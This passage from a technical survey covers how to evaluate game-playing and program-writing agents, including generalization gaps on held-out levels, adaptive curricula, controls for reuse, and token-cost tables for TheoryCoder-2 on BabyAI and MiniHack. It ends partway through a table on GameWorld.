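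If a rule shows up in a fraction *r* of random games, the probability that a test of *N* random games misses it is (1 − *r*)^*N*. With *r* = 0.0253 and *N* = 40, this is about 36 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent takes about 180 games. Aguilar Martín multiplies this probability by the loss in playing strength to estimate the expected harm. More examples didn't help in these experiments, because the language models failed to infer the missing rule even from examples chosen to show it.

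The gap didn't appear in small games with complete rules, where programs that passed the random check were also correct on the positions that mattered in play. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín confirmed this by checking all 5,478 reachable positions.

In the key-and-exit game, the size of the layout would determine how well a check on random moves detects a program that leaves out the lock. In a small room, random moves soon bring an avatar without the key to the exit, which exposes the error. In a large maze, the avatar may never get there by random moves, but a planner using the faulty program will send it straight to the exit. Such an error does less harm in a single-player game than in a board game with an opponent, provided the agent notices that the exit didn't open, corrects its program and makes a new plan. The check on predictions doesn't measure that ability, so the agent has to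 be tested by playing the game.

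## Testing on levels the agent has not trained on

Researchers train an agent on some of a game's levels, stop all learning, and then have it play levels it has never seen. This tests whether the agent has learned the game or only memorized the training levels.

### The generalization gap

In the usual form of the test, the training and test sets have no layouts in common, and both come from the same source, such as one generator with fixed settings. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) gives a formal version of these two conditions. The generalization gap is the difference between the two scores:

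```
gap = average score on training layouts - average score on held-out layouts
```

Suppose a researcher generates 200 layouts of the key-and-exit game, trains an agent on 100 of them, and then tests it once on each of the 200. If the agent wins on 90 of the training layouts and 55 of the others, the gap is 35 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is about 6 points, so the gap is almost certainly real, but its exact size is uncertain.

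An agent can have a small gap between its training and test scores because it plays badly on both sets of layouts. One that wins on 12% of training layouts and 10% of held-out ones has a gap of only 2 points. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) discusses ranking agents by test score, as is usual in other areas of machine learning, and by the gap, which separates generalization from success in training. Readers need both the training and test scores to tell a good agent from one that is equally bad on both sets.

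### Early results in GVGAI

Early work on deep reinforcement learning in GVGAI often did not test agents on held-out levels. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (2018), Rodriguez Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues trained three algorithms on the first level of each of eight games and plotted the reward during training. Their results show which games the algorithms made progress on, but not whether the agents could play a level they had not trained on.

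In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) measured how agents perform on new layouts. They wrote level generators for Zelda, Frogs, Boulderdash and Solarfox, each with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. Higher difficulty meant more enemies or items and a more complicated arrangement. They trained agents with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave some of them a new layout in every episode. The difficulty stayed fixed for some of these agents, while for others it started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss.

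The researchers then tested the agents on 30 generated layouts at each of two difficulties and on the five human-designed layouts that come with each game. The table shows average scores in Zelda after 60 million training steps.

| Training layouts | Generated, difficulty 1 | Human-designed, first four | Human-designed, fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four human-designed | 2.4 | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| Generated, fixed difficulty 1 | 3.6 | 2.0 | −0.6 |
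| Generated, rising difficulty | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| None (random moves) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Highest possible score | 6.9 | 8.5 | 8.0 |

Agents trained on four human-designed Zelda layouts scored 7.4 on those layouts and 1.9 on the fifth. Agents trained on an endless supply of generated layouts did better on new generated ones, but did worse on the fifth human-designed layout than the agents trained on the other four. This is only one layout, but it suggests that the agents trained on generated layouts had learned to play the kind of layout the generator produces, not Zelda in general.

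Raising the difficulty during training helped most in Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers. Agents that trained only at difficulty 1 never won on layouts of that difficulty, while agents that started with easy layouts won 57 percent of the time. Neither group won on any of the human-designed layouts. In Boulderdash, agents trained this way never got past a difficulty of about 0.2, so they practiced only on easy layouts and did worse on hard ones than agents trained only at difficulty 1.

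Most games in GVGAI have no level generator, and the competition's learning track gave agents only a few layouts to practice on. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, tested how well agents play after training on only one or two layouts. They trained three versions of A2C for 50 million frames on four games and ran each trained agent 20 times on all five layouts. These are the win rates of the basic version after training on two layouts.

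| Game | Practice layouts | 1 (%) | 2 (%) | 3 (%) | 4 (%) | 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 1 and 2 | 97 | 97 | 22 | 0 | 3 |
| Missile Command | 1 and 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Zelda | 1 and 5 | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| Seaquest | 1 and 2 | 88 | 82 | 70 | 15 | 10 |
| Seaquest | 1 and 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In Missile Command, the player must stop missiles from destroying cities. The agent won 100 percent of its games on the fifth layout, but that layout has more cities than missiles, so no player can lose and the result is not evidence of generalization. The agent almost never won on the other two held-out layouts.

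Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers, is the exception. In the fourth layout, divers appear five times as often, and delivering four at once earns 1,000 points. Agents that practiced there learned to collect divers and did so in every other layout too. The choice of two practice layouts made more difference here than the choice of algorithm usually did. But the perfect score in the last row averages only two of the three training runs, because Balla and colleagues left out the one that failed.

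They also suggest that some randomness in a game helps, because an agent can memorize a sequence of moves in a fully predictable game like Missile Command. That is plausible, but the four games differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

### How many training levels are enough

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) studied how many training levels an agent needs by varying the number and keeping everything else the same. They used Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games, each with a generator that makes levels with different layouts, graphics and enemy timing. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, always for 200 million steps, and tested them on levels outside the set.

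Agents trained on small sets of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding more levels also raised the training score. This is surprising because a larger set is harder to memorize. Cobbe and colleagues attribute it to the easy levels in a large set, which teach skills the agent can use on the hard ones.

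Apparent progress through a fixed series of levels can also be misleading. In a separate experiment, agents always started at the same first level and moved to the next one after each success, as in many commercial games. They became competent at the first several levels, but when the levels came in a random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing that applied to other levels.

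The number of levels needed depends on the game, the network and the training method. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported substantial overfitting in CoinRun, a Procgen game, with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and noticeable overfitting even with 16,000. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Andres, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) found that about 1,000 layouts were enough on four Minigrid task families. Minigrid layouts vary in fewer ways, and the agent receives object codes instead of pictures, so it makes sense that it would need fewer levels. But the Minigrid agents also trained with a different algorithm and for 10 to 20 million steps, so the games may not explain the whole difference.

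In Procgen, larger networks generalized better, even though they might seem more likely to memorize their training levels. The smallest network hardly learned to play at all.

Because the full experiment takes a lot of compute, Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels, or 200 in an easier version of the games. They chose 500 because generalization begins near that number. A gap between training and test scores is therefore expected under this standard test, and more training levels would probably shrink it. The test compares how well different agents generalize from the same limited number of levels.

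### Generators that adapt to the agent

Justesen and colleagues' method of raising the difficulty is a simple form of adaptive generation, in which the agent's results determine which levels it practices on next. Later methods don't need a difficulty setting.

*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) introduced a method that chooses which past levels the agent should replay. After each episode, it scores the level by how badly the agent predicted its reward. At each step, the error is the reward received, plus the agent's new estimate of future reward, minus its previous estimate. A large error suggests that the agent still has something to learn from the level.

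Some of the time the method draws a new level, and otherwise it replays an old one. Leaving out one tuning exponent, the probability of replaying level *i* is:

```
P(i) = (1 - ρ) × (1/rank_i) / (sum of 1/rank over all levels)
         + ρ   × age_i      / (sum of age over all levels)
```

The level with the highest score has rank 1, and a level's age is the time since the agent last played it. The number ρ sets how much age counts. Suppose three levels, ranked 1, 2 and 3, have ages of 1, 2 and 7. With ρ at 0.3, the agent's chances of getting them are about 41, 25 and 34 percent. The third level has the lowest score, but the agent is more likely to get it than the second because the third level's score is out of date.

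On two Minigrid environments, this rule gradually moved the agent toward harder levels without being given any information about difficulty. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses the rule.

PAIRED, from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), builds new mazes instead. One network places the walls while two agents play the result, and the builder's reward is the amount by which the second agent outscores the first. An impossible maze earns the builder nothing because both agents fail, and so does a trivial one because both succeed. The builder does best with mazes that the first agent can't solve yet but could learn to. In the experiments, its mazes began with short paths and few blocks and became more complex as the agents improved. The researchers then tested the first agent on a separate set of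 mazes. As these got harder, only PAIRED's agents kept succeeding. Agents trained on random mazes failed, as did agents trained on mazes from a builder rewarded for making them lose.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) points out that PAIRED adapts slowly because its level builder has to learn too, while replay can switch levels at once. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports changes, including a reward for more varied behavior, that made PAIRED comparable with replay methods on tests that included Minigrid mazes.

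An agent's success on these training curricula is hard to interpret. If the difficulty rises after each win and falls after each loss, agents of very different ability can all win about half their episodes. Justesen and colleagues' Boulderdash agents scored high in training because their layouts stayed easy. To compare agents, researchers need a shared set of test levels that the adaptive generator never uses. If the curriculum itself is the test, its levels also need a fixed order, so that researchers can see whether earlier levels help agents on later ones.

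### Language models trained on games

The same split works for language models trained through play. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) converted 362 tasks from nine families of games, including 71 Minigrid tasks, into grids of text symbols. They trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 of these tasks for 100 updates of 1,024 episodes each. They periodically tested it on the same 100 tasks with new seeds, and its average score rose from 0.012 to 0.319 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its score on the Procgen tasks improved but stayed below zero.

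This is transfer to new layouts within familiar task families. Creus Castanyer and colleagues did not test the model on GlyphBench tasks that were missing from its training, but they tested it on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles and problems that the model answers without playing a game. For comparison, they trained copies of the model on math problems and on programming problems.

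| Training | Reasoning Gym accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.0 |
| Programming problems | 59.0 |
| Math problems | 62.3 |
| GlyphBench games | 63.5 |

The improvement over the original model is too large to be explained by a lucky choice of problems. It also appeared on the 23 kinds of problem that aren't games, when tested at a smaller token limit. Part of the improvement may come from shorter answers, since the original model hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens in 23 percent of its answers and the game-trained model in 7 percent.

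The advantage over math training is much less certain, because it is only 1.2 points, each kind of training was run once, and math training did better at token limits of 2,000 and 8,000. Training on games made no clear difference on competition math or software engineering.

A separate GlyphBench experiment kept the amount of play fixed, at 6,144 episodes of Snake, and varied the number of episodes per update and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Updating after each group of 32 episodes gives 192 updates, while groups of 512 give only 12. With a suitable learning rate, the smaller groups usually did better. On the easy version, raising the rate fivefold with groups of 32 increased the final score from 0.587 to 0.900. At twice that higher rate, a run with groups of 512 reached 0.613 and then fell to 0.015. These are training scores, so they don't measure generalization,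 but they show that two agents with the same amount of practice can perform very differently because of their training settings.

### Generated and human-designed layouts

Levels from a new seed test whether an agent can handle more layouts from a familiar source. Changing the source can also change the difficulty, which makes a drop in score hard to interpret. For example, on the two Sokoban sets in GVGAI-LLM, Gemini-3-flash scored 68 percent on the generated set and 4 percent on the human-designed set, which comes from an existing collection called XSokoban. With 25 runs on each set, the 95 percent confidence intervals are 48 to 83 percent and 1 to 20 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

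The search agents' results also fell, from between 24 and 40 percent to zero. These agents had no training to overfit, so the human-designed puzzles must be harder. Li and colleagues say that the grids are of similar size, but that players need to take more care in the human-designed puzzles to avoid moves they can't undo.

The easier set may not even have been made by a generator. Li and colleagues also label the Zelda and Boulderdash layouts in their test as generated, whereas Justesen and colleagues describe the framework's layouts for those games as human-designed. If the Sokoban label is wrong too, the comparison is between easy and hard human-designed puzzles.

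Researchers can control for a difference in difficulty between the two sets of levels by also running an agent that has trained on neither, such as a search agent. If the trained agent's score drops much more than the search agent's, the trained agent has probably adapted to the source of its training layouts.

Comparing the layouts directly also helps. Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 hard layouts for each game, reduced each to a point on a two-dimensional map, and looked for clusters. In Boulderdash, all five human-designed layouts lay far from the generated ones, probably because the generator produced more varied, cave-like spaces. In Frogs, one human-designed layout had a river in the starting row, which the generator never produced. An agent trained on that generator's layouts would not have had to cross water from its first move until the test.

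### Faults in the split

A split can fail because the test layouts repeat training layouts. If a generator picks evenly among *k* possible layouts, the probability that a given test layout already appeared among *n* training layouts is 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*n*. The five-by-five Minigrid room described earlier has 32 possible starts. After 100 training seeds, the probability is about 96 percent, so a test on unused seeds would mostly repeat training rooms. Justesen and colleagues estimate that their generators could make around 10^8 layouts at low difficulty and 10^24 at high difficulty, which makes exact repeats rare.

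Near-duplicates are harder to rule out. Two mazes may differ only in the position of an enemy that never gets in the way, so the same moves will win both. It is unclear how much such near-duplicates inflate published scores. A researcher can find exact copies, including rotated and mirrored ones, by comparing layout files. They can then cluster similar layouts and put each cluster entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

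Unsolvable layouts limit the score an agent can reach. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99 percent of the levels in each Procgen game are solvable, but their generators don't guarantee it. If a tenth of all layouts were impossible, a perfect agent would win 90 percent, and a 30-point gap on solvable layouts would be measured as 27. A search agent can check that each layout has a solution, but if it has a time limit, it will also discard layouts that are solvable but hard, which makes the test easier. Layouts that nobody can lose, like the fifth one in Missile Command, inflate the score.

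A shortcut that works on every generated level is more serious, because testing on held-out levels from the same generator can't reveal it. CoinRun normally places its coin at the far right of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learned to run to that end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and still ran to the end. On ordinary test levels, these agents would have looked as if they had learned to collect coins.

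More levels of the same kind don't help. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels and then got the randomly placed coin in 59 percent of its tests. A baseline agent got it 55.5 percent of the time, so most of that success probably came from running into the coin by accident. More variety in the levels does help, as in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the test. The equivalent precaution in the key-and-exit game is to make sure the key doesn't always lie on the way to the exit.

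Researchers can also overfit to the test levels by using them to choose an agent's settings. Suppose they try 20 versions of an agent on 100 test layouts, and each version would win on half of all possible layouts. If the versions' luck is independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59 percent on average, which overstates its ability by about 9 points. "Prioritized Level Replay" reports that setting ρ to 0.3 gave the best test performance on Minigrid. If the researchers chose ρ on the test levels they used for their main results, those results are probably a little too high.

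To avoid this, researchers need a third set of layouts for choosing settings, and should use the test set only after making all their choices. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, recommend a similar separation for the seeds of training runs, which determine, for example, a network's starting weights. They found that the best settings can depend strongly on the seeds used to choose them. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026), a study outside grid games, partly follows this advice. The researchers chose settings with four seeds and reported results from ten new ones. On one benchmark, however, they chose settings on two of the five tasks in each group and reported results for all five, including the two they had used for tuning.

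## Ordering levels so that reuse can be told from relearning

A researcher can stop an agent's learning before a test, but many agents keep learning as they play. For example, a language-model agent may add notes to its prompt, and a program-writing agent may revise its code. If such an agent wins the fifth level of a sequence, the win alone doesn't show whether it used what it learned on the first four or worked out the fifth from scratch.

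Reuse should lower the cost of a level, in actions, training examples or calls to a language model. To measure this, a researcher needs to know what the later level would have cost without the earlier ones:

```
saving = cost from a blank start - cost after the earlier levels
```

Suppose an agent needs 300 actions to win its first layout of the key-and-exit game and 60 to win its second. The second layout may take fewer actions simply because it is smaller. If a fresh copy of the agent wins the second layout in 70 actions, the earlier experience reduced the number needed by only 10.

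### Four controls

| Control | What the researcher does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Blank restart | Erases everything the agent has kept, then gives it the later level | The agent would have done just as well without the earlier levels. |
| Shuffled order | Gives the same levels to copies of the agent in different orders | The later levels look quick only because they are easier. |
| Repeated level | Gives the agent an identical layout again | The agent keeps nothing from one attempt to the next. |
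| Changed rule | Changes a rule without telling the agent, and keeps the layout | The agent ignores what it learned and works only from the current screen. |

A blank restart has to remove the agent's notes, stored programs and any changes to its network. A restarted language model still has the knowledge from its original training, but so does the copy that played the earlier levels, so comparing the two isolates what the agent learned from play. The comparison doesn't show whether the agent learned, for example, that exits need keys or only which action moves it left.

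Shuffling the levels helps separate the effect of their order from the effect of their difficulty. Three levels can come in six orders, and each level takes each place in two of them. Averaged over all six orders, the training needed in first place and in third place covers the same levels, so a difference between the two can't come from the levels' difficulty. Comparing particular orders can also show what the agent reuses. If the key-and-exit game takes less training after another game with a key than after a plain maze, the agent has probably learned something about keys as well as the controls.

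An agent that doesn't improve on a repeated layout is unlikely to improve on a new one. But an agent can win an identical layout by replaying stored moves, so improvement there doesn't show that it has learned the rules. Results on repeated layouts are most useful when compared with results on changing layouts. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for language-model agents.

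When a rule changes, an agent that learned the old rule should do worse than a blank one, at least at first. Suppose the exit in the key-and-exit game now opens only for an avatar *without* the key. An agent that learned the old rule will fetch the key and find the exit shut, while an agent with no expectations may walk straight out. If experience makes no difference, the agent probably wasn't using the old rule. A blank copy of the agent has to play the changed game too, because a language model may expect keys to open exits before it has played anything.

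*NovGrid* (2022) provides rule changes of this kind for any Minigrid environment. One alters how many steps the agent takes with each forward command. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes two others, which take effect at a time the agent doesn't know. In one, the door opens only with a yellow key at first, and later only with a blue one. In the other, lava ends the episode at first but later becomes safe.

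The change to the keys makes the old plan fail, so the agent has to look for a new one. After the change to the lava, an agent that still walks around it reaches the goal, so it may never discover that the rule has changed, and its win rate won't fall. The only sign that it is still following the old rule may be a longer route than necessary.

### BabyAI's pretraining experiments

In the original BabyAI paper in 2018, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated how many demonstrations a network needed to succeed 99 percent of the time on a target task family, with and without pretraining on one or two base families. They trained networks on sets of the scripted bot's demonstrations, each about 15 percent larger than the last, and fitted a curve to the success rates.

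The ranges below are 99 percent credible intervals, in thousands of demonstrations.

| Target family | Pretrained on | Needed after pretraining | Needed from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickupLoc | GoToLocal | 71–89 | 204–241 |
| PutNextLocal | GoToLocal | 188–231 | 245–323 |
| GoTo | GoToLocal | 183–216 | 341–409 |
| GoTo | both GoToLocal and GoToObjMaze | 173–216 | 341–409 |
| GoTo | GoToObjMaze | 444–602 | 341–409 |

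Pretraining helped in the four cases that included GoToLocal. Pretraining on GoToLocal alone cut the demonstrations needed by almost half for GoTo, nearly two thirds for PickupLoc and about a quarter for PutNextLocal, based on the midpoints of the ranges. Pretraining on GoToObjMaze alone raised the number needed for GoTo by about 40 percent. Adding GoToObjMaze to GoToLocal made no clear difference.

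GoToLocal gives practice with named objects and GoToObjMaze gives practice in the maze, so both seem like sensible preparation for GoTo, which combines the two. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues call the result for GoToObjMaze counterintuitive and see it as a sign that deep learning methods often can't take full advantage of a curriculum. One possible explanation is that GoToObjMaze, like GoToObj, has only one object, so the network learns to ignore the instruction and then has to unlearn the habit.

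GoToObjMaze also serves as a control for general practice. It has the same actions, walls and doors as GoTo, but pretraining on it didn't help, so familiarity with Minigrid isn't enough. GoToLocal must have taught the network something more specific, probably how to match words to objects.

These figures leave out the demonstrations used to pretrain on the base family, GoToLocal, which takes about 171,000 to solve. If pretraining used that many, GoToLocal followed by GoTo took about 370,000 in total, compared with 375,000 for GoTo alone. For PickupLoc or PutNextLocal, pretraining on GoToLocal would then have required more demonstrations in total than training on the target level alone.

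Whether a curriculum is worthwhile depends on how many later levels reuse its pretraining. Learning GoToLocal once and then learning each of the three targets separately from that network would take about 660,000 demonstrations, a quarter fewer than the 881,000 needed to learn the three from scratch.

### Goals and network weights in Minigrid

Some agents carry over more than one kind of knowledge, and a good blank restart can show which kind helps. In *Multi-granularity Knowledge Transfer for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave agents four Minigrid tasks in order of increasing difficulty. Their agent, MT-Core, uses a language model to write a series of goals for each task, such as picking up a key, with a reward for each goal. A neural network then learns to reach these goals through reinforcement learning. When the agent solves a task, it stores the goals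 as text in a library, which the language model can consult when it later gets a similar task.

The comparison included agents that start from scratch on each task and agents that carry over their network. Average performance is normalized. Forward transfer compares learning on each task with learning from scratch, so it is zero for agents that carry nothing over.

| Agent | What it carries to the next task | Average performance | Forward transfer |
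|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | nothing | 0.30 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | the network | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| PackNet | a network with the parts used for old tasks protected | 0.20 | −0.09 |
| MT-Core without its library | nothing | 0.47 | 0 |
| MT-Core | goals as text | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| MT-Core with fine-tuning | goals as text and the network | 0.33 | −0.14 |

MT-Core scored 0.65, compared with 0.30 for separate networks. Pan and colleagues also tested a version without the library, in which a language model set the goals but no knowledge carried over from earlier tasks. That version achieved about half of the improvement, so the library accounts for the rest. Without this comparison, all of the improvement might have looked like transfer.

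The agent did worse when it carried over its network, even when it also had the goals. A network trained on one task learns responses that may be wrong for the next. A written goal such as "pick up the blue key" doesn't specify the movements, so the network can learn new ones. In one example, MT-Core had encountered a blue key and its door on the first task, and on the second it quickly learned to fetch the key and unlock the door. The version without a library was still struggling to leave the first room.

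All of these runs ordered the tasks from easy to hard. The restarts from scratch show that earlier tasks helped MT-Core, but testing whether starting with the easy tasks mattered would require shuffling the order.

### How TheoryCoder and TheoryCoder-2 work

Program-writing agents make reuse easier to see because they store their knowledge in files that people can read. One such agent, TheoryCoder (2025), descends from EMPA, which described its theories of a game in VGDL. TheoryCoder writes its theories in Python with the help of a language model.

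TheoryCoder represents a game at two levels of detail. The upper level consists of abstract actions, such as unlocking a door, written in PDDL, the planning language that Vellido and colleagues also used. The lower level is a Python world model that predicts the result of each basic action, such as a turn or a step forward. In the original TheoryCoder, people wrote the abstract actions. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) introduced TheoryCoder-2, in which a language model writes both the abstract actions and the world model.

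These are the abstract actions that people wrote for BabyAI. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the ones that TheoryCoder-2 learned are similar.

| Abstract action | What must be true first | What becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| `pickup` | The agent isn't holding the key. | The agent is holding the key. |
| `unlock` | The agent is holding the key, the key fits the door, and the door isn't unlocked yet. | The door is unlocked. |

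Neither action specifies where anything is, and the prompt for TheoryCoder-2 forbids conditions about spatial relations, so the same two actions can work in any layout. The lower level handles getting to the key.

On a new game, TheoryCoder-2 works as follows:

1. The language model, GPT-4o, receives the starting state as a list of objects and coordinates, a short description of the game, and a few toy examples of abstract actions. It writes a domain file, which contains the abstract actions, and a problem file, which contains the starting conditions and the goal.
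2. The agent takes some random actions and records what each one changes.
3. From these records, the language model writes the Python world model. It also writes small Python functions that check whether a condition such as "unlocked" is true in a given state.
4. A standard planner called Fast Downward finds a sequence of abstract actions that reaches the goal, such as `pickup` and then `unlock`.
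5. For each abstract action, a second planner searches inside the Python world model for basic actions that bring about its result. It uses breadth-first search, which tries all one-action sequences, then all two-action sequences, and so on.
6. The agent carries out the plan and compares each prediction with what happened.
7. If the predictions were wrong and the plan failed, the language model receives the errors and revises the world model. The agent then plans again.

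If the world model leaves out the rule that a locked door blocks the way, breadth-first search will plan a route through the door. When the agent tries that route, the world model predicts that the agent will be in the doorway, but in the game the agent stays where it was. The language model can use that mismatch to identify which prediction to fix.

On later levels, the agent keeps its files and adds to them when necessary. If the old abstract actions are enough, the language model only has to write a new problem file, which is much shorter than the full set of programs.

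### Two sequences of levels

Ahmed and colleagues ordered the games in their main sequence so that later ones would require what the agent had learned in earlier ones. The first is Labyrinth, a VGDL game in which the avatar must reach a goal without touching traps. There the agent learned an abstract action for moving onto an object, which it then reused in Maze and Sokoban.

The next part of the sequence uses BabyAI. Pickup has a single key, and Unlock has a key and a door. Three layouts of the Boss level follow. Each has several rooms and requires the agent to pick things up and unlock doors.

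A separate sequence uses MiniHack, a set of small environments based on the dungeon game *NetHack*. The agent has to reach a staircase in a five-by-five room, then in a fifteen-by-fifteen room, then on a level with traps and another with a monster. On the last level it has to kill a minotaur with a magic wand.

The main comparison is between the full agent and a version that starts every level with blank files. Ahmed and colleagues also ran several other agents, including one that prompted the reasoning model o4-mini for a list of basic actions. Another, LLM+P, used o4-mini to write new PDDL files for each task. A third, WorldCoder, is designed to learn a Python world model from play (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024, *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*). It has no abstract actions, so its planner has to search for the whole solution in basic actions.

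The table shows how many tokens four of the agents used, with totals summed from the rows. Ahmed and colleagues report a lower total for WorldCoder, 437,719, which leaves out the second and third Boss layouts.

| Level | TheoryCoder-2, files kept | TheoryCoder-2, blank files | WorldCoder | o4-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 21,378 | 21,378 | 56,360 | 5,173 |
| Maze | 19,737 | 21,236 | 56,085 | 3,518 |
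| Sokoban | 7,171 | 8,441 | 19,684 | 2,608 |
| BabyAI Pickup | 8,588 | 8,588 | 18,013 | 2,405 |
| BabyAI Unlock | 33,116 | 33,116 | 97,938 | 5,705 |
| BabyAI Boss 1 | 1,961 | 44,725 | 119,330 | 40,960 |
| BabyAI Boss 2 | 2,528 | 45,175 | 120,200 | 49,973 |
| BabyAI Boss 3 | 2,454 | 45,017 | 120,375 | 29,791 |
| MiniHack 5×5 | 5,163 | 5,163 | 8,144 | 1,115 |
| MiniHack 15×15 | 0 | 4,837 | 0 | 1,402 |
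| MiniHack Traps | 0 | 5,007 | 0 | 9,110 |
| MiniHack Monster | 0 | 6,125 | 0 | 1,290 |
| MiniHack Wand | 19,433 | 19,433 | 62,165 | 4,176 |
| Total | 121,529 | 268,241 | 678,294 | 157,226 |

The agent used between 1,961 and 2,528 tokens on each of the three Boss layouts when it kept its files, and about 45,000 on each when it started with blank files. Over all five BabyAI stages, it used 48,647 tokens with its files and 176,621 without them, or 72 percent fewer with them. This is good evidence of reuse because both versions have the same language model and planners and play the same layouts, so the difference must come from what the agent kept.

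Whether TheoryCoder-2 uses fewer tokens than o4-mini alone also depends on reuse. It used fewer in total with its files, and many more with blank files. Tokens from different models differ in price and computation, so the totals are only a rough comparison.

Keeping the files saved much less in the first part of the sequence, only 7 percent on Maze and 15 percent on Sokoban. The agent reused its abstract action for moving but still used 19,737 tokens on Maze, so it must have rewritten most of its other code. A claim that an agent "reused" an earlier skill can be true even when the agent relearned nearly everything else.

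### Where the savings come from

A curriculum lets the agent keep what it has learned and puts the levels in a helpful order. The version with blank files removes both, so comparing it with the curriculum doesn't show whether the order helped.

Token counts for the BabyAI stages suggest that the easier levels contributed little. The agent used 41,704 tokens on Pickup and Unlock together, and 43,665 including the first Boss layout. Starting on that layout with blank files took 44,725 tokens, so the easier levels had saved only 1,060 tokens, or about 2 percent, by that point. Most of the saving came from the other two Boss layouts.

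An agent might have saved almost as many tokens without the easier levels. Suppose it started on the first Boss layout with blank files and kept what it wrote there for the other two. If it then used 2,528 and 2,454 tokens on those layouts, as it did with the curriculum, the total would be 49,707, only 1,060 more than the 48,647 for the full BabyAI sequence. Ahmed and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would separate the benefit of keeping the files from the benefit of the order. Files written on a Boss layout might not transfer as well as files written on simpler levels.

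A shuffled order would help for the same reason. Ahmed and colleagues mention making shuffled versions of the curriculum, but their token table doesn't include any.

The figures for Unlock are also odd. Both versions used exactly 33,116 tokens, although one had already learned to pick up a key and the other had blank files. Two separate runs are unlikely to match exactly by chance, so the two columns probably report the same run. If so, the table can't show whether learning Pickup first reduced the tokens needed for Unlock.

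The curriculum reduced token use but didn't raise the success rate. Ahmed and colleagues report that the agent could solve the same tasks starting with blank files, but with more tokens. In the BabyAI experiments, the benefit of pretraining was likewise that the agent needed fewer examples. A test that recorded only wins would have missed both effects.

Every agent failed the second Boss layout, including TheoryCoder-2 with its files. The total saving includes the 42,647 tokens it saved there, even though it failed. Without that layout, the BabyAI token counts are 46,119 and 131,446, a saving of 65 percent. This is still large, but it is based on only two successful Boss layouts. The table gives one figure for each level and agent, so it is unclear how much token use varies between runs.

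Those two layouts are weak evidence about BabyAI's BossLevel family as a whole, which also requires placing objects next to each other and following sequences of commands. Ahmed and colleagues chose the layouts because they combine picking up and unlocking, which makes them right for testing whether the agent can combine two skills. Testing on a larger random sample of layouts would show how often those skills are enough.

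On MiniHack, TheoryCoder-2 used no tokens on three levels after the five-by-five room. WorldCoder also used none, with only a single Python world model, so this kind of saving doesn't require abstract actions. Only TheoryCoder-2 solved the wand level, but it used 19,433 tokens with or without the earlier files, so its success doesn't show that those files helped.

Zero tokens means that the agent ran its old programs without querying the language model. It could reach the staircase without learning about traps or monsters, even on the levels that contained them. These levels therefore test transfer to new layouts well. They are a poor test of whether the agent can add a rule to what it knows, because that requires levels where its old plan fails.

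The agent also got substantial help with the rules. Its prompt for BabyAI explains that doors block the way until opened and that a locked door needs a key of the same color. The MiniHack prompt explains how to aim and fire the wand. Both versions of the agent received these descriptions, so the comparison between them is fair. But the agent probably used fewer tokens mostly because it had less work to do turning known rules into code, so the reduction is weaker evidence about reusing rules that an agent discovers for itself. The quality of that code also depends on how the state describes objects such as doors.

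Changing a rule would make a stronger test. In the BabyAI world model that TheoryCoder-2 wrote, a locked door opens with a key of the same color. A researcher could use NovGrid to make a yellow door open only with a blue key, and remove the statement about matching colors from the prompt. The agent's first plan would fail if it was using the old rule. It would then need to revise the part of its code that matches keys to doors, while the code for turning, walking and picking things up would still be correct. If the repair took a few thousand tokens and starting from scratch took 45,000, that would show that the agent can replace one rule and keep the rest.

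### GameWorld's five levels

Some benchmarks call a set of levels a "curriculum" even though no agent learns from them in order. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 170 tasks in 34 browser games to test language models that can read images, then sorted the games into five levels by the main ability each requires.

| Level | Main ability | Number of games | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
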